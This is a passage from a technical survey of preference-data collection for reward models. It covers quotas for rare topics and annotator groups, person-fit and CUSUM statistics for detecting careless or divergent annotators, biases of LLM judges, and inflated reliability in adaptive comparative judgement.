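Even when all errors are equally harmful, rare topics should get a larger share of the labels than their share of use, because the first few hundred labels on a topic help much more than the same number added to 60,000. In practice, topics share many features, so the model also learns something about medical answers from coding labels, and rare topics need a smaller boost than the table suggests.

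The team can estimate users' average preference from an unbalanced dataset by weighting each label by its topic's share of use divided by its share of labels. With the harm-weighted quotas, a crisis label would count about 0.05 and an everyday one about 1.9. If the labels are otherwise equally informative, 100,000 of them would estimate the average about as precisely as 64,000 labels collected in proportion to use. That is a considerable loss if the team only wants the average, but it gets 20 times as many crisis labels as it would by matching use.

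#### Coverage without a blueprint

Some recent methods try to cover a dataset without predefined categories. *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects training examples that combine images and text, groups similar examples into clusters and gives each cluster a quota proportional to its size. It then fills each quota with examples that are uncertain but dissimilar. The quotas prevent the selection from neglecting a cluster, but they also reproduce the pool's proportions. If 70% of a pool is about coding because coding prompts were easy to collect, about 70% of the selection will be too.

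*Select Smarter, Not More* (2026) uses an item response model to choose examples for comparing prompts. It warns that if the two leading prompts differ only on questions about date formats, a rule that looks for discriminating examples will choose only those questions. To prevent this, it uses a coverage score, which adds up how similar each example in the pool is to the closest selected one. The weight on this score shrinks in later rounds, when the model's estimates are better. If a campaign has a quota for medical labels because medical errors are dangerous, the quota shouldn't shrink in this way, because better estimates don't make those errors less dangerous.

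D-optimal selection provides some coverage on its own. In a small simulation from *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), it gave more weight to a rare kind of example than uniform sampling did and improved the worst-case reward. But it can't cover differences that the features don't capture, so it doesn't replace quotas for important topics.

### Covering different types of response

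Topic, language and risk category are properties of a prompt, whereas length and style also depend on how the two responses differ. If the more accurate response is usually the longer one, it is hard to tell from the labels which of the two qualities annotators value. When the differences in accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of each quality's estimated weight is about 2.8 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A quota for pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate would reduce this correlation.

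Adaptive selection can't meet a quota for a type of response that the pool doesn't contain. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, no choice of pairs can show who would prefer it.

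A survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India used 60 everyday prompts with responses written to reflect different values. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their responses leaned toward secular values and self-expression. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled independently from one model contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasized economic and physical security. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help.

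The remedy was to ask one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, though the prompt didn't name the values. In a campaign with 10,000 similar prompts, about 6,000 would have at least one traditional response, up from about 1,500, which would be enough to meet a quota of 2,000. The increase is large, but the exact percentages are uncertain because the language model that classified the responses was 80–91% accurate on examples written for the study.

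The wider range of responses also improved training. Zhang and colleagues used four alignment methods to try to steer models toward each set of values. All four methods worked poorly with ordinary samples, even when the samples came from 21 models, and much better with sets of four responses that a single model had written together. Before adjusting its selection rule, a team should therefore check whether the pool contains the differences it wants to learn about.

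### Choosing annotators for coverage

When groups of annotators disagree, the quota for each group affects the estimated reward difference as well as its precision. Suppose 80% of users have a reward difference of +1 for a pair of responses and 20% have a difference of −1. If the annotators include both groups in the same proportions, the best-fitting shared difference is about 0.57. If the groups are equal in number, it is zero. Collecting more labels can't determine which value is right, because the two designs measure different averages.

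If the model has separate weights for each group, equal quotas are usually better. If the team collected 10,000 labels in proportion to use, the smaller group would supply 2,000, and its standard errors would be twice those of the larger group. With 5,000 labels from each group, the team can estimate both groups' preferences equally precisely and decide afterward how to combine them.

Zhang and colleagues used their method of writing responses together to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the same five countries. The dataset includes samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing several characteristics at once is the same kind of problem as assembling a test, with people in place of items. In *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, Baharav and Flanigan (2024) study this problem for citizens' assemblies, where an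 algorithm randomly selects a panel of volunteers that meets several quotas. Random selection matters because a program that only looks for a valid panel could keep choosing the same few people with rare combinations of characteristics.

Demographic quotas don't always change the labels, however. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten people about each of a set of everyday dilemmas and found that the recorded groups favored actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Groups with similar rates can still disagree, because they may favor the trait in different situations. People in the same country also differ so much that a sample balanced by nationality may be lopsided in its values. A short questionnaire about the relevant values would give the team a more direct basis for quotas.

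Quotas become more important when an algorithm also chooses the annotators. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability β, making the chance of preferring A to B σ(β(r_A − r_B)), and then select the most informative combination of comparison and annotator. Reliability works like an item's discrimination, so on near ties an annotator with β = 2 seems four times as informative as one with β = 1.

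But a low β can also mean that an annotator has different tastes. Suppose all reward differences are 1 in size, and one annotator is as consistent as the rest but has the opposite preference on a fifth of the pairs. The model would estimate that person's β at about 0.57 and treat their labels on near ties as a third as informative as other people's. A rule that maximizes information would then send them less work, and the dataset would lose the preferences that were most important to sample.

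A minimum for each group prevents this, but it should apply within important topics as well as overall. Otherwise, a campaign could have equal numbers of older and younger annotators while the younger ones label every safety comparison. The 0–1 program can enforce these minimums if it has a variable for each possible assignment of a comparison to an annotator. The rules then limit each annotator's workload, match languages and require, for instance, that each of four age groups provide at least 20% of the safety labels.

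## Detecting annotators and comparisons that do not fit the model

An annotator who clicks at random can still fill every quota in a campaign, and if most of the comparisons are near ties, the labels will look normal. Test makers use fit statistics to find answers that the assumed model makes improbable. They distinguish four problems:

- Person misfit: one person's answers are improbable given their estimated ability, for instance because they miss easy questions and get hard ones right.
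- Item misfit: many people's answers to one item are improbable, perhaps because its answer key is wrong.
- Item drift: an item's properties change over time, as when a leaked question becomes easier.
- Differential item functioning: people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly.

*Detection of Person Misfit in Computerized Adaptive Tests with Polytomous Items* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2000) lists seeing questions in advance, faking on personality tests and lack of motivation among the causes of person misfit. *Using Cumulative Sum Control Chart to Detect Aberrant Responses in Educational Assessments* (Wan and Keller, 2023) cites a study in which around 10% of examinees answered carelessly.

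### The standardized log-likelihood

One of the most popular person-fit statistics, l_z, compares the log-likelihood of a person's answers with the value that the model predicts. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, gives a form equivalent to

l_z = Σ (Xᵢ − pᵢ)·Lᵢ / √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·Lᵢ²], where Lᵢ = log[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)].

In a test, Xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pᵢ is the predicted chance of a correct answer. In a comparison, Xᵢ can be 1 if the annotator picks the response that the reward model scores higher, and pᵢ is the predicted chance of that choice. For people who fit the model, l_z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and if it is normally distributed, 5% of them score below −1.64. Large negative values indicate misfit.

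Suppose the model gives the higher-scoring responses in three comparisons chances of winning of 90%, 80% and 60%. An annotator who disagrees only on the first has an l_z of −1.74, while one who disagrees only on the third has 0.29, because a disagreement lowers l_z more when the model gave the annotator's choice a smaller chance of winning.

### Why near ties hide carelessness

When pᵢ is one half, Lᵢ is log 1, which is zero. If every prediction is 50:50, all possible sets of answers are equally likely, so the log-likelihood has no variance and l_z is zero divided by zero. The table shows how well 20 comparisons can distinguish an annotator who fits the model from one who picks at random.

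| Predicted chance of agreement | Expected agreements, fitting annotator | Expected agreements, random annotator | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 15 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 18 | 10 | 6.0 |

Random answers are easier to spot in an adaptive test. *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, a guide to fit analysis, suggests comparing a person's percentage of correct answers with the 50% that the test aims for. Someone who guesses on five-option questions gets only about 20% right. But this check would miss a random annotator who compares near ties, because they would pick the higher-scoring response about 50% of the time, as the model predicts.

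Even so, when van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer (1999) simulated people who fit the model in *The null distribution of person-fit statistics for conventional and adaptive tests*, l_z did not follow its theoretical distribution in adaptive tests. Neither did l_z*, a version that corrects for the use of an estimated ability. Test makers therefore could not rely on the usual cutoffs, and simulating the distribution from the estimated ability was also problematic.

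The correction in l_z* addresses a second weakness, which also affects fixed tests. The ability estimate comes from the same answers used to compute the statistic, so it moves toward them and makes them look less surprising. Sinharay's derivation shows that this reduces the statistic's variance, so standard cutoffs flag too few people. In the extreme case where every item has the same difficulty under the one-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood estimate makes the predicted number of correct answers equal the actual number. The numerator of l_z is then zero however the person behaved.

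This second weakness matters little when all annotators share a reward model. If one person supplies 400 of 100,000 labels, their answers hardly affect the predictions. With a personalized reward model, each user's answers determine that user's weights, and both weaknesses apply.

#### Graded answers

Asking annotators how much better one response is would help detect those who don't fit the model. In simulated adaptive tests whose items had more than two ordered answers, van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer found that the distribution of l_z stayed close to normal. Suppose that on near ties, annotators who fit the model choose the five points of a preference scale 5%, 25%, 40%, 25% and 5% of the time. An annotator who picks all five points equally often would choose each extreme 20% of the time instead of 5%, and after 20 such comparisons their l_z would average about −4.4. But this wouldn't catch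 someone who always clicks the middle option.

### Check pairs

A campaign that selects near ties can also insert check pairs, whose answers the model predicts confidently. If each of 20 check pairs has a predicted answer with probability 0.9, an annotator who fits the model agrees with about 18 of the predictions, with a standard deviation of 1.3, and one who clicks at random agrees with about 10. Flagging everyone who agrees with 14 or fewer catches 98% of random annotators and wrongly flags 1% of those who fit the model. The same rule catches 27% of annotators who click at random on three comparisons in ten and answer the rest carefully, so detecting occasional carelessness requires more check pairs.

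The cutoff depends on the 0.9 being right. If careful people agree on only 80% of these pairs, the same rule flags 20% of them. A team should therefore check the model's confidence on randomly drawn comparisons held out of training.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter rule for their Community Alignment dataset. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, and they removed anyone who failed two or more. They removed more than 350 annotators for failing several quality or performance checks, and required a written justification for 28% of the annotations in the main phase. Removal after two failures is reasonable if the answers are obvious. If careful annotators pass each test 99% of the time, the rule removes fewer than 2% of them over 20 tests. If the tests were instead 20 check pairs on which the model predicts the annotator's choice with probability 0.9, the rule would remove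 61% of the annotators who fit the model.

Twenty check pairs among 400 comparisons use 5% of the budget, and their labels add little to the reward model. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes a way to select highly certain preference pairs as check pairs, but notes that annotators can defeat them by colluding. Rotating the check pairs makes this harder.

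A check pair that compares a wrong sum with a correct one tests whether annotators are paying attention. Comparing a religious reply with a secular one would test their values instead, and using that comparison as a check pair would remove the annotators who hold the less common view.

### Changes partway through the work

Annotators may start carefully and get tired. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) statistic, which factories first used to monitor production, adds up the differences between observed and predicted answers in order. It keeps two running totals:

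C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + X − p)
C⁻ = min(0, previous C⁻ + X − p)

C⁺ and C⁻ both start at zero. C⁺ grows during a run of better answers than predicted, and C⁻ falls during a run of worse ones. On check pairs predicted at 0.9, each agreement adds 0.1 and each disagreement subtracts 0.9, but C⁻ never rises above zero. If an annotator agrees twice, disagrees, agrees and then disagrees twice, the successive values of C⁻ are 0, 0, −0.9, −0.8, −1.7 and −2.6.

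Suppose an annotator agrees on 27 of the first 30 check pairs, then starts clicking at random and agrees on five of the next ten. The total of 32 out of 40 is only 2.1 standard deviations below the expected 36. C⁻ falls by about 4 during the last ten pairs, which is more than four standard deviations for ten pairs. Because C⁻ can never rise above zero, the earlier good work does not offset this fall as it does in the total.

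The cutoff has to allow for the many stretches in which bad luck could occur. Wan and Keller set it by simulating 10,000 people who fit the model on a 40-item test, recording each person's most extreme values, and taking the outer 2.5% on each side. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the cutoffs were equivalent to 4.6 and −4.6 on the scale used here. They also pass on a suggestion to date the change from the point before the crossing where the total was closest to zero. A team could then discard only the labels after that point.

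In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer, 2001), CUSUM procedures detected misfit in simulated adaptive tests better than other statistics did. False alarms occurred at about the intended rate unless the groups of items were too small. But the method can't detect random clicking on near ties, because the expected difference is still zero. It can detect an annotator who always clicks the response on the left if X records which side they chose, instead of whether they chose the higher-scoring response. After 20 near ties, C⁺ would reach 10, or 4.5 standard deviations.

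### Comparisons that misfit

Test makers often use mean squares to check whether items fit the model. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) distinguishes outfit, which weights all answers equally, from infit, which weights them by information. Both have an expected value of 1. Outfit is the average of (X − p)²/[p(1 − p)], so at p = 0.9 an answer that agrees with the model's prediction contributes 0.11 and one that disagrees contributes 9. At p = 0.5, every answer contributes 1, so mean squares can't detect misfit on near ties.

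The same statistics work for raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) flags raters whose infit or outfit is outside the conventional range of 0.5 to 1.5. That range would be too strict for a set of 20 check pairs where the model predicts each answer with probability 0.9. Disagreeing with four of those predictions gives a mean square of 1.9, and 13% of annotators who fit the model would disagree with at least four.

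Most comparisons get only one label, which isn't enough to tell whether the pair is bad or the annotator gave an unusual label. A team can pool comparisons of the same kind, or collect more labels on pairs where a reliable annotator disagreed with a confident prediction. If other reliable annotators also disagree with the prediction, the problem is in the pair or the reward model. One response may contain an error that the model's features don't capture, or the prompt may be ambiguous.

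#### Drift

Glas (2003), in *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*, used simulations to evaluate three methods for detecting drift in adaptive testing, including a CUSUM. All three had moderate to good power to detect changes in difficulty and guessing, but they couldn't easily identify which parameter had changed. In each period, the method in *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) instead updates the probability that each item has already changed.

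Repeating the same check pairs during an annotation campaign can reveal drift. If agreement on one pair falls from 90% to 75% between two weeks with 100 labels each, the drop is 2.8 standard errors. A drop on this pair alone suggests a problem with the pair, such as a fact that is now out of date, while a drop on all check pairs suggests that the annotators or their instructions have changed. If agreement rises to 100%, the answers may have leaked.

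#### Differences between groups

*AltRA-Test* (2026), which tests whether an LLM can replace human annotators, shows that pooling annotators can hide differences between groups. The researchers used DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that many people had rated for safety. Four LLMs passed when the human panels came from the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Two of the other three failed only among Latinx annotators. The failures were narrow, so this is evidence of a small mismatch, but the pooled test did not detect it.

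### Disagreement between careful annotators

In most testing, responses that do not fit the model cast doubt on the score, but in preference data they may reveal something the model should have represented. This can also happen in personality testing. In *Detection of aberrant item score patterns in a computerized personality test* (2010), researchers gave an adaptive test to 428 people and followed up with other measures and interviews. They found that people with similar trait estimates sometimes needed different interpretations.

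In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how often annotators disagree in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each of 10,461 comparisons. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of them. On the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6% of the time, counting ties, and chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the full dataset, experts and crowdworkers disagreed about as often when the language models being compared were far apart in quality as when they were close.

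The ranking of the six language models in the dataset was the same with either pool's labels, but Jha estimates that with ten models, switching pools would change the ranking 86% of the time. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so differences between the pools may affect them more than rankings, though Jha did not train one. The 9.2% also matters for check pairs, because a pair on which crowdworkers agree may be a bad test of experts. A team should therefore verify check pairs within the pool that will see them.

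More training for annotators won't remove every disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health experts who evaluated AI safety, attributes their disagreement to different professional frameworks and norms. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a label can reflect a stable preference, a weak one that depends on context, or none at all. Showing the same pair again later, with the responses in the opposite order, gives some indication of which kind of label it is.

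#### Models of annotator reliability

A reliability model estimates how much to trust each annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has an unobserved true preference. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that they choose each label for each true preference. The method alternates between estimating the true preferences from the labels and estimating the matrices from those preferences.

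Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, the odds in favor of A are 9 × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method favors A even though the majority chose B.

The method's weak point is its assumption that there is one true preference. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer formal answers and three prefer casual ones. If all the comparisons are about formality, the method may rate the three as almost always wrong and count their votes for casual answers as evidence for formal ones. The single reliability number discussed under annotator quotas has a similar problem. It also stays fixed across contexts, as Liu and colleagues point out, even though someone may be an excellent judge of code and a poor judge of poetry.

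Disagreement alone does not show whether an annotator is careless or holds a different view. *AltRA-Test* warns that diverse labels do not distinguish a minority perspective from noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues that preference datasets should preserve differences in values, also calls telling the two apart a practical challenge. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the mixture of annotator types. If half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits 50:50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. Rankings from individual annotators would reveal the two groups.

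A practical test is to fit separate weights to half of an annotator's labels and see whether they predict the other half better than the shared weights do. This distinguishes an annotator who prefers casual answers from one who labels at random, because random labels can't be predicted.

### Preferences that go in circles

No reward function fits circular preferences, but one cycle of A over B, B over C and C over A is weak evidence that an annotator has them. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, noise alone produces a cycle in about 13% of cases under the Bradley–Terry model. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges. Noise, circular preferences or both could produce such rates.

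Repeating each comparison allows a stricter test. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 65% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires A to beat C at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found violations of this rule in the choices of every language model on every dataset tested, and sampling noise could not explain them. The test covered only LLMs, so it doesn't show how common such violations are among people.

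*ELSPR* (2025) gives two causes of cycles: differences too small for the judge to notice, and responses that each excel in a different quality. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of unreliable judgments worth filtering out, but acknowledges that some cycles are legitimate. Filtering makes sense when the differences are too small to notice, but when each response excels in a different quality, it discards real preferences because they don't fit the model.

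A group can also have circular preferences even when none of its members do. Suppose a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the reward model would treat each pair as a tie despite these majorities. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) reports a simulation in which about 6% of possible mixtures of rankings of three responses produced circular group preferences.

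### Matching the response to the cause

| Likely cause | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Failed check pairs on many topics, or different answers to repeated pairs | Discard the labels from the affected period, then retrain or remove the annotator |
| A flawed pair | Several reliable annotators contradict the same confident prediction | Have someone read the pair, then correct or drop it |
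| Circular preferences | The same person repeats the same cycle | Keep the labels and look for missing features, or use a model that allows cycles |
| Different values | Disagreement that topic or style predicts, from someone who passes check pairs | Keep the labels and fit separate weights for groups or individuals |

Whether to remove annotators who disagree with the others also depends on why the team is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgments, annotators who provide independent evidence, and annotators who have the authority to decide how the model should behave. Low agreement with the designers is a reason for removal only in the first case. OpenAI's InstructGPT project selected annotators partly by agreement. Anthropic's researchers did not filter by agreement when collecting the Helpful and Harmless data,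 and banned only a few people whose work was very poor. They hoped that a larger, more diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

### LLM judges as systematic misfit

Random errors by many annotators tend to cancel out, but a single LLM judge repeats its errors across the whole dataset. Jha found that three open-weight judges agreed with MultiPref's crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with its experts. Swapping the order of the responses reversed 24–45% of the judges' verdicts. When only the output format changed, one judge gave the same verdict on 47% of comparisons.

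Fit statistics won't reveal such biases if the judge also supplied most of the training labels. The reward model will have learned these biases, so the judge will fit well and the people who disagree with it will appear to fit poorly. Detecting the biases requires human labels on some of the same comparisons.

LLM judges also struggle with different material than people do. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* measured how hard each summary in a set was to judge, after accounting for its quality. The correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for LLMs was only 0.28, and it fell to 0.22 when the misfitting raters were excluded. Routing comparisons to people whenever the judge seems unsure would therefore miss many of the cases that people find hard.

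#### How selection exposes a balanced bias

A team can calibrate a judge against human labels, so that people choose a response 60% of the time when the judge gives it a 60% chance. But Du and colleagues point out that this holds only for the mixture of comparisons used in calibration, and active selection changes the mixture.

Suppose a judge gives the longer response a 60% chance on both casual and technical questions, while people choose it 50% of the time on casual questions and 70% on technical ones. In a calibration set with equal numbers of each, people choose the longer response 60% of the time, so the judge looks perfectly calibrated. A rule that favors near ties will select more casual questions. If they make up 80% of the batch, people would choose the longer response 54% of the time, but the judge's estimate would still be 60%. A model with length as its only feature would give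 length a weight of 0.41 if fit to the judge's labels, and 0.16 if fit to human labels on the same comparisons.

#### The adjusted information matrix

Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, models the judge's bias and allows for it when selecting comparisons. The log-odds of the judge's choice are

w·d + a·g.

As before, w holds the human reward weights and d is the difference in features. The new list g describes aspects of the comparison that affect only the judge, and a holds their weights. Human labels follow the same model without the a·g term.

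The information matrix now has three parts: A for the human weights, B for the bias weights and C for the overlap between them. The information that remains about human preferences is

A − C·B⁻¹·Cᵀ.

The subtracted term is the information lost by having to estimate the bias as well. Suppose a judge may favor both longer responses and whichever response comes first, and its choices are close to 50:50. If the longer response always comes first, the two tendencies can't be separated using the labels, and no information about length remains. If it comes first 80% of the time, C is 0.6 times A, B equals A, and 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the information remains. If it comes first half the time, C is zero and no information is lost.

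The method selects the comparisons that minimize the policy's expected regret, using this adjusted matrix and the policy weighting described earlier.

#### The gain and how it can reverse

On the Chatbot Arena data, across 17 judges, the method had 29.1% lower regret than a matched rule. The matched rule used the same policy weighting and corrected for bias in the final fit, but not when selecting comparisons. It did worse than D-optimal selection, so the method's gain over D-optimal selection seems to come from adjusting for bias when selecting comparisons.

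The advantage shrank as the budget for judge labels grew. With 512 human and 1,024 judge labels, the 95% confidence intervals for the differences from both rules included zero.

The method also needs a good model of the bias. Du and colleagues show that the expected regret is approximately

Φ/n + K/m,

where n is the number of new judge labels, m is the amount of earlier data used to learn the bias features, and Φ and K depend on the selection rule. The adjusted rule can have a lower Φ but a higher K, so errors in the bias features can cancel its advantage or reverse it. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, it did worse than the matched rule when there were 240 earlier units, each with one human and one judge label. The two were about equal at 960, and the adjusted rule was better at 1,920.

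In the Arena experiment, the researchers learned the bias features from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. That is more than eight times the largest judge budget, and they did not count these comparisons toward the budgets. At five dollars each, the human labels alone would cost about $43,000, so the method makes most sense for a team that already has such data.

Leaving the bias out of the final fit would be a worse mistake than using the wrong selection rule. In another simulation by Du and colleagues, with 3,840 labels, the scaled regret was 0.70 with the correct bias term, 0.76 with an unnecessary extra term and 27.6 with no bias term. A team with little earlier data can keep simple bias terms in the final fit but leave them out of selection, as the matched rule does. It should also randomize the order of the responses, which reduces the overlap with position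 bias and requires no extra labels.

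## Estimating reliability and deciding when to stop

Annotation campaigns usually stop when the money runs out. Many adaptive tests instead stop when the score is precise enough. This saves questions, but it only works if the precision is estimated correctly, and adaptive selection can make measurements look far more precise than they are. The clearest example comes from a method of grading essays in which people compare pairs, as they do in preference labeling.

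### Rules for ending a test

A fixed-length test gives everyone the same number of items. This is easy to schedule and explain, but people with unusual abilities get less precise scores because the bank has fewer items that suit them.

Stopping each test at a target standard error gives everyone about the same precision, but test lengths vary. A target of 0.33 requires information of 1/0.33², or about 9.2. An item with discrimination a = 1.5 supplies at most 1.5²/4 = 0.56, so the test needs 17 well-targeted items. If every item's difficulty is 1 away from the person's ability, it needs 28.

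Some people can't reach the target in a reasonable time. Suppose a very able person's answers have supplied 5 units of information, and the hardest items left, also with a = 1.5, have difficulties 2 below that person's ability. Each would add only 0.10 units, so reaching 9.2 would take 42 more items. A minimum expected gain rule ends the test when the best remaining item would improve the estimate by less than a set amount. Here, one more item would lower the standard error from 0.447 to 0.443, so a rule requiring an improvement of at least 0.005 would end the test.

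A campaign can copy this rule using the highest D-optimal score left in the candidate pool, which takes no extra computation. But the score is calculated from the reward model's features, so if they leave out something annotators care about, the score can be close to zero while the model still has a lot to learn.

### The dispute over adaptive comparative judgement

In comparative judgement, judges see two pieces of students' work at a time and say which is better. The Bradley–Terry model then turns their choices into a score for each piece. Adaptive comparative judgement uses the results so far to pair pieces with similar scores.

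Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, traces the adaptive method to a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. For the first four rounds, the project's software paired portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a chess tournament. It then paired portfolios whose scores differed by about 0.67, so that the better one should win two times out of three. The reported reliability for 357 portfolios was 0.95.

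Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, reported an even higher reliability of 0.97. Twenty-three teachers and examiners made 3,519 comparisons among 564 geography essays, about 12 per essay. When two people marked a similar question in the usual way, their marks correlated at only 0.59.

The statistic behind these figures is scale separation reliability:

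1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores).

The essays' scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical standard error of 0.81, which gives a reliability of 1 − 0.81²/4.96² = 0.97. An error of 0.81 isn't small, so the high reliability comes from the wide spread of the scores, which is hard to believe. It implies that judges will prefer the better of two essays one standard deviation apart 99.3% of the time. If the standard deviation were 1.8 and the error stayed the same, the reliability would be 0.80.

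In 2015, Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate this statistic. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports that it can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random. Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed the adaptive method, objected that the simulations were unrealistic.

Bramley and Vitello responded with an experiment on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam students in England take at 16. Eighteen judges compared adaptively chosen pairs, and 16 others compared random pairs. The first group also compared 20 of the essays in almost every possible combination, which showed how far the adaptive scores were stretched. The adaptive design's reported reliability was 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correcting for the stretching. The random design's reliability was 0.72, but its scores correlated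 slightly better with outside measures.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalyzed these data in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. The last column of the table uses a correction they recommend for adaptive designs.

| Data | Judgments per essay | Standard deviation of scores, as first reported | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive pairs | 14.4 | 4.65 | 1.91 |
| Random pairs | 13.3 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
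| All judgments combined | 31.3 | 1.52 | 1.34 |

The same essays seemed three times as spread out in the adaptive data as in all the data combined. A difference of one standard deviation between two essays implies that judges would split 99:1 on the adaptive scale, compared with 82:18 on the combined scale.

A more direct check is to repeat the judging with new people. If the reliability is 0.95, the two sets of scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports that when two teams ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, the rankings correlated at only 0.64, although the reliability statistic was 0.95. In two studies of mathematics, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 and the statistic was around 0.9, so the statistic doesn't always overstate reliability by much.

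#### What the developers changed

The software's developers accepted the criticism. In 2018, Rangel-Smith and Lynch published simulations in which the inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges were inconsistent. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the scores of paired pieces, and advised against trusting the statistic before round 15 with a gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a gap of 2.5. Kimbell discussed these changes with Bramley, who thought a gap of 1.5 was sensible but asked whether adaptivity was still worth using.

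A calculation suggests that he was at least partly right. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic, a random pair supplies 0.125 units of information on average. A pair with a true gap of 1.5 supplies 0.149, only a fifth more, and one with a gap of 2.5 supplies 0.070, much less than a random pair. The adaptive design does somewhat better in practice because estimated gaps tend to be larger than the true ones. Still, most of the original advantage came from the close pairs that the developers gave up.

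#### How many comparisons each piece needs

A comparison gives at most 0.25 units of information about a piece's score, so ten comparisons leave a standard error of at least 0.63. Reliability can then reach about 0.9 if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.9, but it can't get much above 0.7 if their standard deviation is 1.

This dependence on the spread may partly explain why recommendations differ so much. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) concluded from 101 datasets that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough, but that researchers should require a reliability of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), a simulation study that also examined the accuracy of the estimated spread and the standard errors, recommends 41 comparisons per piece.

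*Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) borrows the target standard error from adaptive testing, because a high overall reliability doesn't guarantee a precise score for every piece. In a trial with 50 students' writing, the software stopped comparing a piece when its standard error reached 0.40, or after 40 comparisons. Reaching 0.40 takes at least 25 comparisons, and reaching 0.30 takes at least 45.

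RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, a blog post from the company that now runs the original software, says that inflated reliability was a real problem but that the developers have addressed it. It suggests planning for about ten comparisons per piece, watching the reliability during judging, and adding rounds if it is still below 0.8. This stopping rule is risky because the reliability estimate is least trustworthy in the early rounds, and a team that stops the first time it reaches 0.8 will sometimes have done so because of a chance fluctuation.

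### How pairing by current scores stretches the scale

If judges choose at random, every essay has a 50% chance of winning each comparison, so the number of wins varies just as much with random pairs as with adaptive ones. The extra spread with adaptive pairs therefore comes from the choice of opponents, which is the only difference.

When all of an essay's opponents have the same score, the model's estimate for the essay is that score plus the natural logarithm of its ratio of wins to losses. An essay that wins 9 of 12 comparisons against average opponents, which score 0, gets log 3, or 1.1. Adaptive pairing matches an essay that gets a few lucky wins early on with others that have also been winning. If those opponents have scores of 1.5, the same 9 wins out of 12 give the essay 2.6. Unlucky early losses lower an essay's score in the same way. Further comparisons among the lucky essays show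 which of them is best, but reveal little about how much better the group really is than the rest.

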